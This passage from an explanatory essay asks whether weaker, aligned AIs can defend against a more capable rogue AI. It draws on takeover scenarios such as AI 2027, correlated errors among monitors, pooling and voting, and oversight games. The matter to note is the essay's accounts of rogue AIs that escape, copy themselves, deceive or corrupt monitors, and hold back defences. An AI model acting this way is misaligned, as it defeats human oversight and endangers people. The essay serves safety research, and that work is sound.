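A government that recognised an emergency might change its laws quickly. According to the post, this is possible, but looser rules for defensive AIs could themselves endanger people. The legal argument is therefore strongest for the period before anyone in power believes there is an emergency, which is also when a cautious rogue AI would do most of its preparation.

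Slow approval and limited powers could make a security AI at capability level 100 lose to a rogue agent at level 90.

### Buterin's reply: defenders get new technology too

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the well-known AI takeover scenario *AI 2027* lets the attacker's technology advance rapidly while everyone else's stays roughly where it was. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published the scenario in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 fills the prairies with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill most of the rest.

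Buterin points out that people in the same scenario have cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and says a world with such good medicine should also have far better protection against disease. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

He still thinks such a war would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it may never attack if the attack would probably at least partly fail. A defender may therefore only have to make the AI's victory uncertain, which takes less capability than defeating it.

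Buterin's argument has three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin thinks people can still meet all three conditions, but he calls his arguments speculative and says they get stronger the later superhuman AI arrives.

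Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly superintelligent rival could foil any particular method of attack by preparing for it, but he doubts that there would be such a rival. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading company's misaligned AIs use their lead to get rid of competitors. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin relies on to install the lamps, would then be on the wrong side or wouldn't exist.

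Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, adds in the comments that AIs would build the defensive technology, and the best AIs would all be allied. They could leave out whichever device would have stopped them, or make it badly. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, suggests checking for this by having the AI and a group of human experts each list the 50 most promising defences. If the experts think of a great idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence that it is holding back. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the important ones, and that people would never agree that this proved anything. Davidson's check seems worth doing, but it can only catch an AI hiding ideas that humans can think of.

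They also disagree about how far behind a defender can be. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because building things on a large scale takes years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack succeeds if attack time < lag time + defence time, which helps explain the disagreement. If the rogue needs 24 months to build factories and weapons, a defender six months behind has 18 months to prepare. That is enough for air filters if people can install them in a year, but not if installation also takes 24 months. Slow construction saves the defender only if it slows the attacker more, or if people start building before they have a powerful AI to help.

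Throughout, Buterin's defender is only slightly less capable than the rogue AI. He says that defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. His argument suggests that a security AI at level 95 could hold off a rogue at level 100, but that doesn't help a company that can't align anything above level 60. The lamps and filters are the exception, because once people have installed them they work without any AI.

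Buterin wants more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo would also choose armour where possible, but he notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day.

### Is there a single offence-defence balance?

Byrnes and Buterin disagree about whether attacking or defending will be easier. Researchers in international security have debated the same question for decades, mostly about wars between states. They compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it, and call the ratio the offence-defence balance. If invading a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, the ratio is 3:1, which favours defence, while a ratio of 1:2 would favour offence.

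The Course Correct, an essay series on AI and biotechnology, objects that there is no single balance between attack and defence. The invader that faces odds of 3:1 when it wants half the country might face 1:1 when it wants all of it, because a small population would have to spread its defences too thinly. The ratio also changes when the two sides swap roles. If the mountain country could attack the invader for a sixth of what the invader would spend on defence, the essay multiplies the two ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, to get 1:2. Both countries then have a reason to attack, although invading the mountains would still be expensive.

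The company and its agent also swap roles when the company goes from guarding its own servers to hunting for copies of the agent on other people's machines. The agent is then the defender, and it has had time to prepare and knows where it is hiding. A company could be very good at guarding its servers but hopeless at finding those copies.

Defences can also help an attacker. In another of the essay's examples, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out its neighbours. One neighbour has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never dared to use because the disease might spread back across the border. Once the walls are up, it no longer has to fear that. The essay concludes that people should develop defences carefully and for particular conflicts, and shouldn't expect a technology to make the world safer just because it looks defensive.

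Some optimists, such as the economist Maxwell Tabarrok, rely on history. He pointed out that the rate of death in war shows no long-run trend across centuries of new weapons, and took this as a sign that the balance between offence and defence rarely shifts much. One possible reason is that attackers must also defend themselves, so whoever invents a new weapon soon wants protection against it. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a large shift to predictions that "peak oil" would bring down civilisation. The comparison is reasonable if more attacks lead people to spend more on defence, as higher oil prices led them to look for more oil.

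In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies to Tabarrok that war deaths don't measure the balance between offence and defence, since strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. More importantly, an attacker may need only a brief advantage. Many states have destroyed others, and the victims gained nothing when the balance later returned. O'Keefe also thinks that an AI might not need protection from its own weapons. If it poisoned the air, people would have to live in sealed buildings, while an AI that no longer needed human workers could carry on much as before.

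That last difference seriously weakens arguments from history, because human attackers have always needed breathable air. It matters much less in a contest over software, since a rogue AI also runs on computers and must protect them from attack.

### Cyberattack, disease and persuasion

Less intelligent defenders have their best chance in computer security, at least in the long run. Today an attacker can look for flaws in software that millions of people already use. Buterin expects that developers will eventually use AIs to find the flaws before release, leaving attackers little to discover. He admits that some flaws will remain, because people struggle to say exactly what a program should do, and because companies will choose more features over perfect code where security matters less. He doesn't expect either problem to affect the systems that keep people alive. His evidence that software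 is improving is rather weak, since it includes a trend line based on an AI tool's survey of bug rates, but his argument doesn't depend on that line.

People can use mathematics to prove that a program lacks a whole class of flaws, and also to protect messages from a more capable AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the RAND Corporation point out that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and information theory. They imagine an AI trying to read a message between two people, who add defences as it gets more capable. Finally, the people use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so even perfect reasoning can't find the right one.

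The AI can still try to steal the key, and keeping it on a computer with no internet connection doesn't make it completely safe. Humans made the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to slow the attacker and give people another chance to notice it, as in the ten-step calculation, but they don't promise perfect protection.

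The danger lies in the years before software improves. Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, thinks in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI may eventually check every line of code and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. But Lahav warns against assuming the next few years will look like that, because AI is currently increasing attackers' abilities faster than defenders'. Like O'Keefe's conquered states, a company that can't replace its old software yet isn't helped by a better balance between attack and defense later on.

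Against engineered disease, defenders can use equipment to make up part of their shortfall in capability. An ultraviolet lamp kills a germ regardless of how clever the germ's designer was. Still, *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favouring offence at present. The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as seeing an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, though he thinks future technology could conceivably shift it towards defence.

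Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, and each case infects about 15 people where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to 0.83, which is less than one new infection per case, so the outbreak would die out.

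This works only if the measures reach nearly everyone. Suppose that a tenth of infections happen in places with no filters, tests or treatments. Each case then causes 1.5 new infections in those places and, even after the full reduction, 0.75 elsewhere. The total is 2.25, so the disease keeps spreading. The hard part for defenders is installing ordinary equipment almost everywhere, years in advance, and a smarter security AI can't do much about that in the week of an attack.

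Early detection could save some of that time. Buterin wants sensors that read the genetic material in the air or water and flag viruses nobody has seen before. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they look for known sequences. A weapon that has to spread silently through a dozen cities would give such sensors many chances to detect it. However, Buterin accepts that his biological defences don't cover mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The immune system might not recognise such organisms. He argues only that mirror life couldn't give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

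Persuasion is the hardest of the three. Buterin proposes giving everyone a loyal personal AI that runs on their own device and warns them of tricks. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early step. Since it would be hard to give everyone a good version quickly, he suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

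The analyser has an easier task than the persuader in one respect, because it only has to tell its owner to wait and ask somebody else, not refute a brilliant argument. But it has to recognise when that advice is necessary, and it has to be loyal, which Kokotajlo points out nobody in his scenario knows how to achieve. In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Such an AI may still be possible, but his question is a good reason not to assume that defences will arrive on time just because they are possible.

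People can rely less on spotting lies if they change how they make decisions. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve dangerous actions, partly because a rogue can't be sure of persuading anyone and risks discovery whenever it tries. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each of three people independently, it has less than a 1% chance of persuading all three. If the same story would persuade either all of them or none, that chance stays at 20%. The company could require three signatures before anyone hands over control of its servers, which would probably stop a strange email from the copying agent. It would do much less against the AIs in Kokotajlo's scenario, which have already won the trust of the company's leaders and the government and advise the people who would have to sign.

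## Can many weaker AIs together match one stronger AI?

A company whose security AI is at level 60 can run a thousand copies of it against a rogue agent at level 100, or rent security AIs from several developers and use them all at once. Pooling means combining many AI systems or copies so that together they do what none could do alone. If pooling works, the defenders can match the rogue as a group while each one stays at a level where people can align it.

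Some people who fear an AI takeover already argue from numbers in this way, but with the many AIs on the attacker's side. In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so its owner could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and rent more computers.

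Anyone who thinks such numbers could defeat humanity can't object in principle to defenders relying on numbers too. However, Karnofsky's copies have roughly human skills, and some may match unusually well-paid scientists and engineers. He argues that numbers can decide a contest between rough equals. The pooling reply works only if numbers can also make up for a gap in skill, which depends on how the defenders combine their work and what that work is.

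### Voting

The simplest method is to ask many AIs the same question and take the majority's answer. Suppose 101 security AIs judge whether a program is a disguised copy of the agent, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average about 61 of them are right, and the number seldom falls as low as 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

This is the Condorcet jury theorem, and it also works in reverse. If each AI is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore helps when the typical member is more likely to be right than wrong, such as when judging whether an ordinary email is a scam. When a clever rogue AI has designed a question to mislead the group, the majority can be wrong more often than any single member.

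The 98% also depends on the AIs making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the same disguises fool all of them, and that these disguises appear in 10% of programs. To be right 60% of the time overall, each AI must be right about two-thirds of the time on the other programs. The majority then gets nearly all of those right, which brings its total to just under 90%. Adding more AIs that are fooled by the same disguises can't raise the total above 90%. Mistakes that several systems make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

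Even 90% is too optimistic against the copying agent, because that figure holds only if programs arrive at random, and the agent chooses its own disguise. If it finds the blind spot, it can disguise every copy to exploit that spot, and the majority will be wrong about all of them.

Real AI systems share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two models that are both right will agree anyway. On average, the pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, against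 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company overlapped more, as one would expect. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance:

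similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a company uses two monitors that answer yes or no and are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and both be wrong on 1% of cases. If they actually agree 95% of the time, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, and both are wrong on 7.5% of cases. Adding the second monitor then cuts undetected errors from 10% to 7.5%, rather than to 1%.

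The trend slightly favours pools of weaker AIs, because their mistakes should overlap less than those of the best models. But weaker AIs also make more mistakes, and those mistakes still overlap much more than they would by chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles a group of monitors looking through the same files. Each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so part of the overlap comes from models correctly passing over the same people. But a company with 20 AI monitors shouldn't assume that one will catch what another overlooks.

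### Repeated attempts with a checker

On some tasks, a group succeeds if any one member does. If an AI has a 1% chance of writing a working repair for a software flaw, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An AI with a one-in-a-million chance would need about three million attempts to do as well, and extra attempts don't help an AI that has no chance at all.

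Someone also has to identify which repairs work. Suppose a checker accepts every good repair but also 1% of the bad ones. If about three of 300 attempts succeed, it will accept those and about three bad ones. If the AI succeeded only once in 10,000 tries, the same checker would accept about 100 bad repairs for every good one. So the less capable the AI making the attempts, the more reliable the checker has to be.

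The best-known early study of this method is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a set of real software problems and used automatic tests to check whether each repair worked. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt.

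Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same supporting software, solved 26.7% for $51. However, the owner of a stronger model could also make 250 attempts. A weaker AI can therefore overtake a stronger one that tries once, but this is useful against a rogue only if the rogue can't also try again.

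Given the same total computing power, the smaller of two Llama models solved more problems in school mathematics and formal proof, but the larger one almost always did better at competitive programming.

Without a good checker, most of the benefit disappeared. Brown and colleagues had the small Llama model write up to 10,000 answers to each of a set of harder mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 98.4% of the problems. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the success rate only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

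They also found that repetition didn't help eight models from the Pythia family, which failed every competitive programming problem even after 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training had included less code. These failures don't prove that success is impossible, since a model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 10,000 times about 37% of the time. But if the chance is one in a billion, repetition is little use to a company that needs an answer this week.

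Repeated attempts help a defender most when the results can be checked automatically. The company can test a suspected software flaw by trying to exploit it on a spare machine. Formal proofs about software are even better suited, since a program can check them. A proof that passes is equally trustworthy whether a weak AI found it on its ten-thousandth attempt or a stronger AI found it on its first. It is much harder to check that no copy of the agent remains on the network, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

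Using another AI as the checker brings back correlated errors, because the checker is most likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

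### Longer computation

A company can also give a weaker AI more computing power for each decision, so that it examines more possibilities before acting. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far this can replace better training. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches possible continuations before each move, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512.

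He found that a program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it had about 15 times as much computing power during the game. If the pattern continued, a program with a hundredth of the training would need 15 × 15 = 225 times as much. But each program's gains from searching further eventually levelled off, so extra computing power could make up for only so much missing training.

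Jones also measured how much training improved play, using Elo ratings, which predict how often each of two players will win from the gap between their scores. Ten times as much training raised a program's rating by about 500 points, and twice as much raised it by about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three against a program with half the training.

The same odds appear in a simpler game, which Jones credits to Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws beats a player with one exactly two-thirds of the time. If real contests worked this way, only the total computing power on each side would matter, so ten weak players who pooled their draws would equal one player with ten times the power of each.

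This is about the best case for pooling, and Jones warned that the match might be a coincidence. This case also leaves out the difficulty real defenders have in picking the best suggestion. It may take a very good player to see which of ten suggested moves is best, while anyone can see which of ten numbers is highest.

Later work supports the part about training. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with computing power in a similar way in the board games Connect Four and Pentago too. All three games have fixed rules and show both players the whole board. Thinking longer should help a security AI most when it can work out the consequences of each option, such as when it checks every way a stolen password could give access to a server. It helps less when the AI lacks crucial facts, such as which employee the agent has bribed.

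### Dividing the work

Some jobs are too large for one AI but can be split into parts that weaker AIs can manage. A company searching 10,000 servers can assign ten servers to each of 1,000 security AIs. Each AI can work alone until it finds something.

Splitting a difficult job into steps can help even more if people can check each step. Suppose a repair takes five steps, and a weak AI gets each one right one time in ten. It completes the whole repair about once in 100,000 attempts, so it would need roughly 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. But if people can check each step before the AI starts the next, it needs ten tries per step on average, or 50 in all. Somebody still has to work out what the five steps are, though, and that may take the most skill.

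Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when teams of AI agents do better than a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team type, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one type of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In others, the agents debated, or a coordinator assigned and checked the work, or both. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent. The table gives average success rates, and figures marked "about" come from rounded percentages.

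| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

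Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings, another could follow the news, and a third could look at operations. But making an object in Minecraft mostly meant looking up a recipe and following it, so teams invented extra jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget discussing them. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teamwork made almost no difference.

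The researchers conclude that using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That fits most of the table, though the best teams still gained a little on office tasks. If the pattern holds, teams help most when their members are weak at the task, which is encouraging for defenders with weak AIs. But the Minecraft results may reflect the order of the steps as much as the agents' skill.

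Coordination took up more of the work as teams grew. For a team of *n* agents, the number of rounds of reasoning was roughly

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Doubling a large team therefore multiplies the rounds by about 3.3. The formula predicts about 157 rounds for ten agents, while a single agent took about seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found a limit when agents built web applications. The amount of text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. That measures cost, so larger teams might still do better work at a higher price.

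Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each team the same total budget as a single agent. But the point of pooling AIs is to use more computing power than one AI could, and a company defending itself against a rogue might well be willing to pay for that. Their results are therefore better evidence about when teamwork is efficient than about the most a large, expensive team could achieve. They also did not test hundreds of agents working with little need to communicate, as in the server search.

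Thirteen teams that searched the web combined weaker and stronger models. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. In teams with a coordinator, having strong workers mattered more than having a strong coordinator. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on one strong AI to get excellent work out of many weaker ones.

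### Kasparov versus the World

In a famous 1999 test of whether many weaker players together could match a stronger one, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. The World Team had about a day and a half to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

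The team did much better than the crowd that Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten in 1996, probably largely because it was better organised. Microsoft, which ran the event, had recruited four strong young players to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a shared analysis so that members didn't repeat each other's work. On the tenth move she found an idea that had not appeared in any recorded game, and the team played it. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from then until the 50th.

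Later computer analysis showed that the team could still have drawn after its 50th move. Four moves later, Krush recommended a losing move, and the voters chose it over another adviser's suggestion that would have saved the game. The team had gained a great deal by following its best-organised member, but it also followed her when she was wrong.

The game shows that a well-organised group can nearly match an opponent whom almost none of its members could seriously challenge alone. But the team's strength may not have come from its weak players, because several grandmasters helped and many members used chess programs, two years after the computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match. The slow pace also helped, but a company that spent a day and a half on each decision would give the copying agent plenty of time to act.

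More recent games have had mixed results. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drew with a team of about 143,000 after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The team also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. The year before, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of around 70,000, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. These were single games against different opponents, so they don't show that the larger team did better because of its size. Chess is also an easier test for the weaker side than defending against a rogue AI, because a chess opponent can't change the rules or hide its pieces.

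### What can a rogue do about a crowd?

The copying agent can also increase its numbers. If it takes ten security AIs to match one copy, the company needs ten for every copy, and more each time the agent breaks into another machine. The company starts with more computers, but it has to keep that lead. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs could be even more dangerous than one with many, because a single rogue could then copy itself with little competition for server space. Defenders that occupy those servers use up what Christiano calls free energy, leaving less for a rogue to take.

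The agent's copies share blind spots just as the defenders do, but this hurts them less. An attacker making repeated attempts often needs only one success, and it can tell at once whether each attempt worked, as when it tries a password. Defenders can also check their results this easily when they look for flaws in their own software, but usually not when they judge whether a stranger is telling the truth.

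Having many defenders also helps only if they side with humans. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between many AIs wouldn't keep people safe if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against them. A thousand copies of one security AI share its goals as well as its blind spots, so if one copy is misaligned, they probably all are. Using AIs from several developers reduces that danger, but similar training methods might still produce similar faults.

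Coordination takes time, and an agent that can move in seconds can act before a group of defenders finishes debating. The company can partly address this by choosing which tasks to give to many AIs. Thousands of AIs can look for software flaws months before an attack, when delay does little harm, and can search separate servers without much discussion. Following an agent as it moves from server to server is harder to divide, because each AI needs to know what the others have just seen. For that job, a few fast defenders could be more useful than a large group.

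A more capable rogue can also deceive or take over some of the members, and a large group of barely competent members is fragile against this. In the earlier example, 101 voters were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right 98% of the time. If the rogue makes ten of them vote for the wrong answer, the majority's accuracy falls to about 81%. If it controls 20, the majority is right only about a third of the time. But if the honest voters were each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, even with 20 members under the rogue's control.

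The World Team had both kinds of trouble. Kasparov read its public discussions during the game and later said he had used them to his advantage. Microsoft had to throw out the votes for one move because of ballot stuffing. The company could keep its security AIs' discussions private and have them judge each case independently, so that the agent would have to fool them one by one. But AIs that can't talk to each other also can't correct each other's mistakes. And if they are all copies of one model, a lie that fools the first will probably fool the rest.

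Finally, some problems may need an insight that no member has. A thousand AIs that don't understand how the agent hides are like the Pythia models, which gained nothing from 10,000 attempts. Sometimes people can break the problem into steps that a weaker AI can manage, or avoid it by cutting the power. Defenders can also learn from the attacker, since it is usually easier to understand a trick after seeing it than to invent it. If the agent uses a new method on one server and a monitor records it, every other security AI can have the record within seconds. This only works if somebody notices the first attack and the company survives it.

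## What happens when weaker AIs are tested against stronger ones?

A security AI at level 60 and a rogue at level 100 are invented examples, so they don't give the odds of a real contest. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such odds by having language models of different abilities play four games against each other. Scalable oversight means methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI. In each game, a guard tries to keep control and an opponent, called Houdini, tries to get past it.

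### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

The researchers used Elo ratings, as Jones did for Hex, and calculated each side's chances from the gap between them:

guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400)).

A guard wins half its games when the ratings are equal, about 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points behind, 9% at 400, and about 1% at 800.

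That 9% applies only if the guard is 400 points behind at the game itself. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model can be far ahead in those ratings but not at a particular task, such as spotting a flaw in a program. Suppose that 100 more points of general ability bring only 50 more points in some game, and that neither role has an advantage. A guard that is 400 points behind in general ability is then 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

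To find the relationship, the researchers had every pair of models play each other. For each game, they gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Engels and colleagues expected skill at any one task to follow a three-part curve as general ability increases. Below some level of general ability, a system can't do the task at all, and a slight improvement doesn't help, just as a bright toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, skill rises steadily with general ability until it reaches what the researchers call saturation, where the system does the task as well as anyone could and extra ability adds nothing.

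In a simple counting game used to test the idea, two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A superintelligence playing second would lose to a child who had memorised those numbers. When language models wrote programs to play the game, the results roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once the models had found the winning method.

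Suppose each level of capability adds 10 rating points at some defensive task. A security AI at level 60 is then 400 points behind a rogue AI at level 100 and wins 9% of the time. But if capability beyond level 60 doesn't improve either side's performance at the task, the two are equally good and the security AI wins half the time. On such a task, *d*, the level that an effective defender needs, doesn't rise as the rogue's level rises past 60.

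A ceiling makes the attacker's extra ability useless, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender wins. In the counting game, the second player always loses to a perfect opponent. So defenders need a task that has a low ceiling and favours their side, like guarding a server whose software is already proven free of a whole class of flaws.

People can sometimes turn a harder task into one of this kind. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to help decide whether other AI agents had broken their instructions or made up their results. The judge answered simple questions about what the agent had done, and a proof-checking program combined the answers into a verdict. In their example, an agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, although the user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival. An AI that reads the whole record may overlook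 the mismatch, but a program that compares the two dates will catch it.

With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. Judges that gave overall verdicts were 78–85% accurate on the smallest agents but only 62–71% accurate on the largest. However, three frontier models decided which verdicts counted as correct, so the small judge may have copied some of their mistakes. On two tests that didn't focus on deception, the method was only 64–84% accurate, even with a frontier model as the judge. The remaining errors came mostly from turning instructions into exact rules and from misreading what the agent had done, neither of which the proof-checking program can correct.

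### Four games

Engels and colleagues chose games that resemble parts of a defender's job. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy among them. The enemy removes a player each night, and the survivors discuss and vote by day. The villagers represent the defenders, so the game bears on whether several weaker AIs can pool their abilities against a stronger one.

In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and the guard judges which is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful flaw in a working program, and the guard reviews the program. The researchers asked the guard five times and took the majority verdict. Wargames is set at a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates. After five simulated months, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped.

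More capable models were better guards in all four games, although only slightly better in Backdoor Code. Extra general ability hardly helped the opponents in Debate and Wargames. In Mafia it helped them less than it helped the guards, and in Backdoor Code it helped them more than it helped the guards.

The Backdoor Code result is less worrying than it looks. The more capable models won more often because they more often produced a flaw that worked. The guard was about as likely to catch a working flaw whichever model wrote it. This kind of improvement must stop once nearly every attempt produces a working flaw, so extrapolating these results in a straight line may exaggerate how well much stronger attackers would do.

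### Nested oversight

A security AI might not have to take on a much stronger AI directly. In nested oversight, people use a trusted AI to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger AI passes, it helps check the next one, and so on up to the strongest. The security AI at level 60 would check an AI at level 70, which would then check one at level 80.

This wouldn't help against an agent that had already escaped, since the company would have no time to build the intermediate AIs. It is a way to get a trustworthy defender at level 100 before anyone needs one. In the terms of the original argument, it raises *a*, the highest level at which people can align a defender.

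Every step has to succeed, because an AI that passes its check by deceiving the guard becomes the next guard. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. Suppose that one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let *g* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps, and *e* the number of points by which a guard leads an opponent of the same general ability. The chance that every check succeeds is then

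(1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *e*) / 400))^(−*n*).

Suppose there is a gap of 800 points in a game that favours guards by 400. If one guard covers the whole gap, it is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each guard is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time. Using more than four steps slightly lowers the chain's success rate.

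If the game favours neither side, adding oversight steps lowers the guards' chance of success. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent succeeds 9% of the time in a single step, but four steps of 100 points all succeed less than 2% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that a single step was also best whenever the game favoured the opponent. Nested oversight can therefore help only if the game already favours the guards.

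They then estimated how often oversight would succeed in each game if the target's general ability were 400 points above the first guard's and people chose the best number of steps.

| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so Debate is not a clear exception. In Wargames, the opponents' general ability made little difference, so the low figure mainly reflects how badly weak monitors do against any opponent.

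The Mafia estimate is discouraging for pooling, since five villagers, acting as guards, face a single enemy. But the villagers don't know whom to trust and have to plan in front of their enemy, whereas a company can keep its security AIs' discussions private. The researchers tested only five villagers against one enemy, so the study doesn't show whether 50 would do better.

A company would also face such contests repeatedly. If it succeeds 90% of the time and faces one a month, it will probably fail at least once within seven months.

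### How far to trust the estimates

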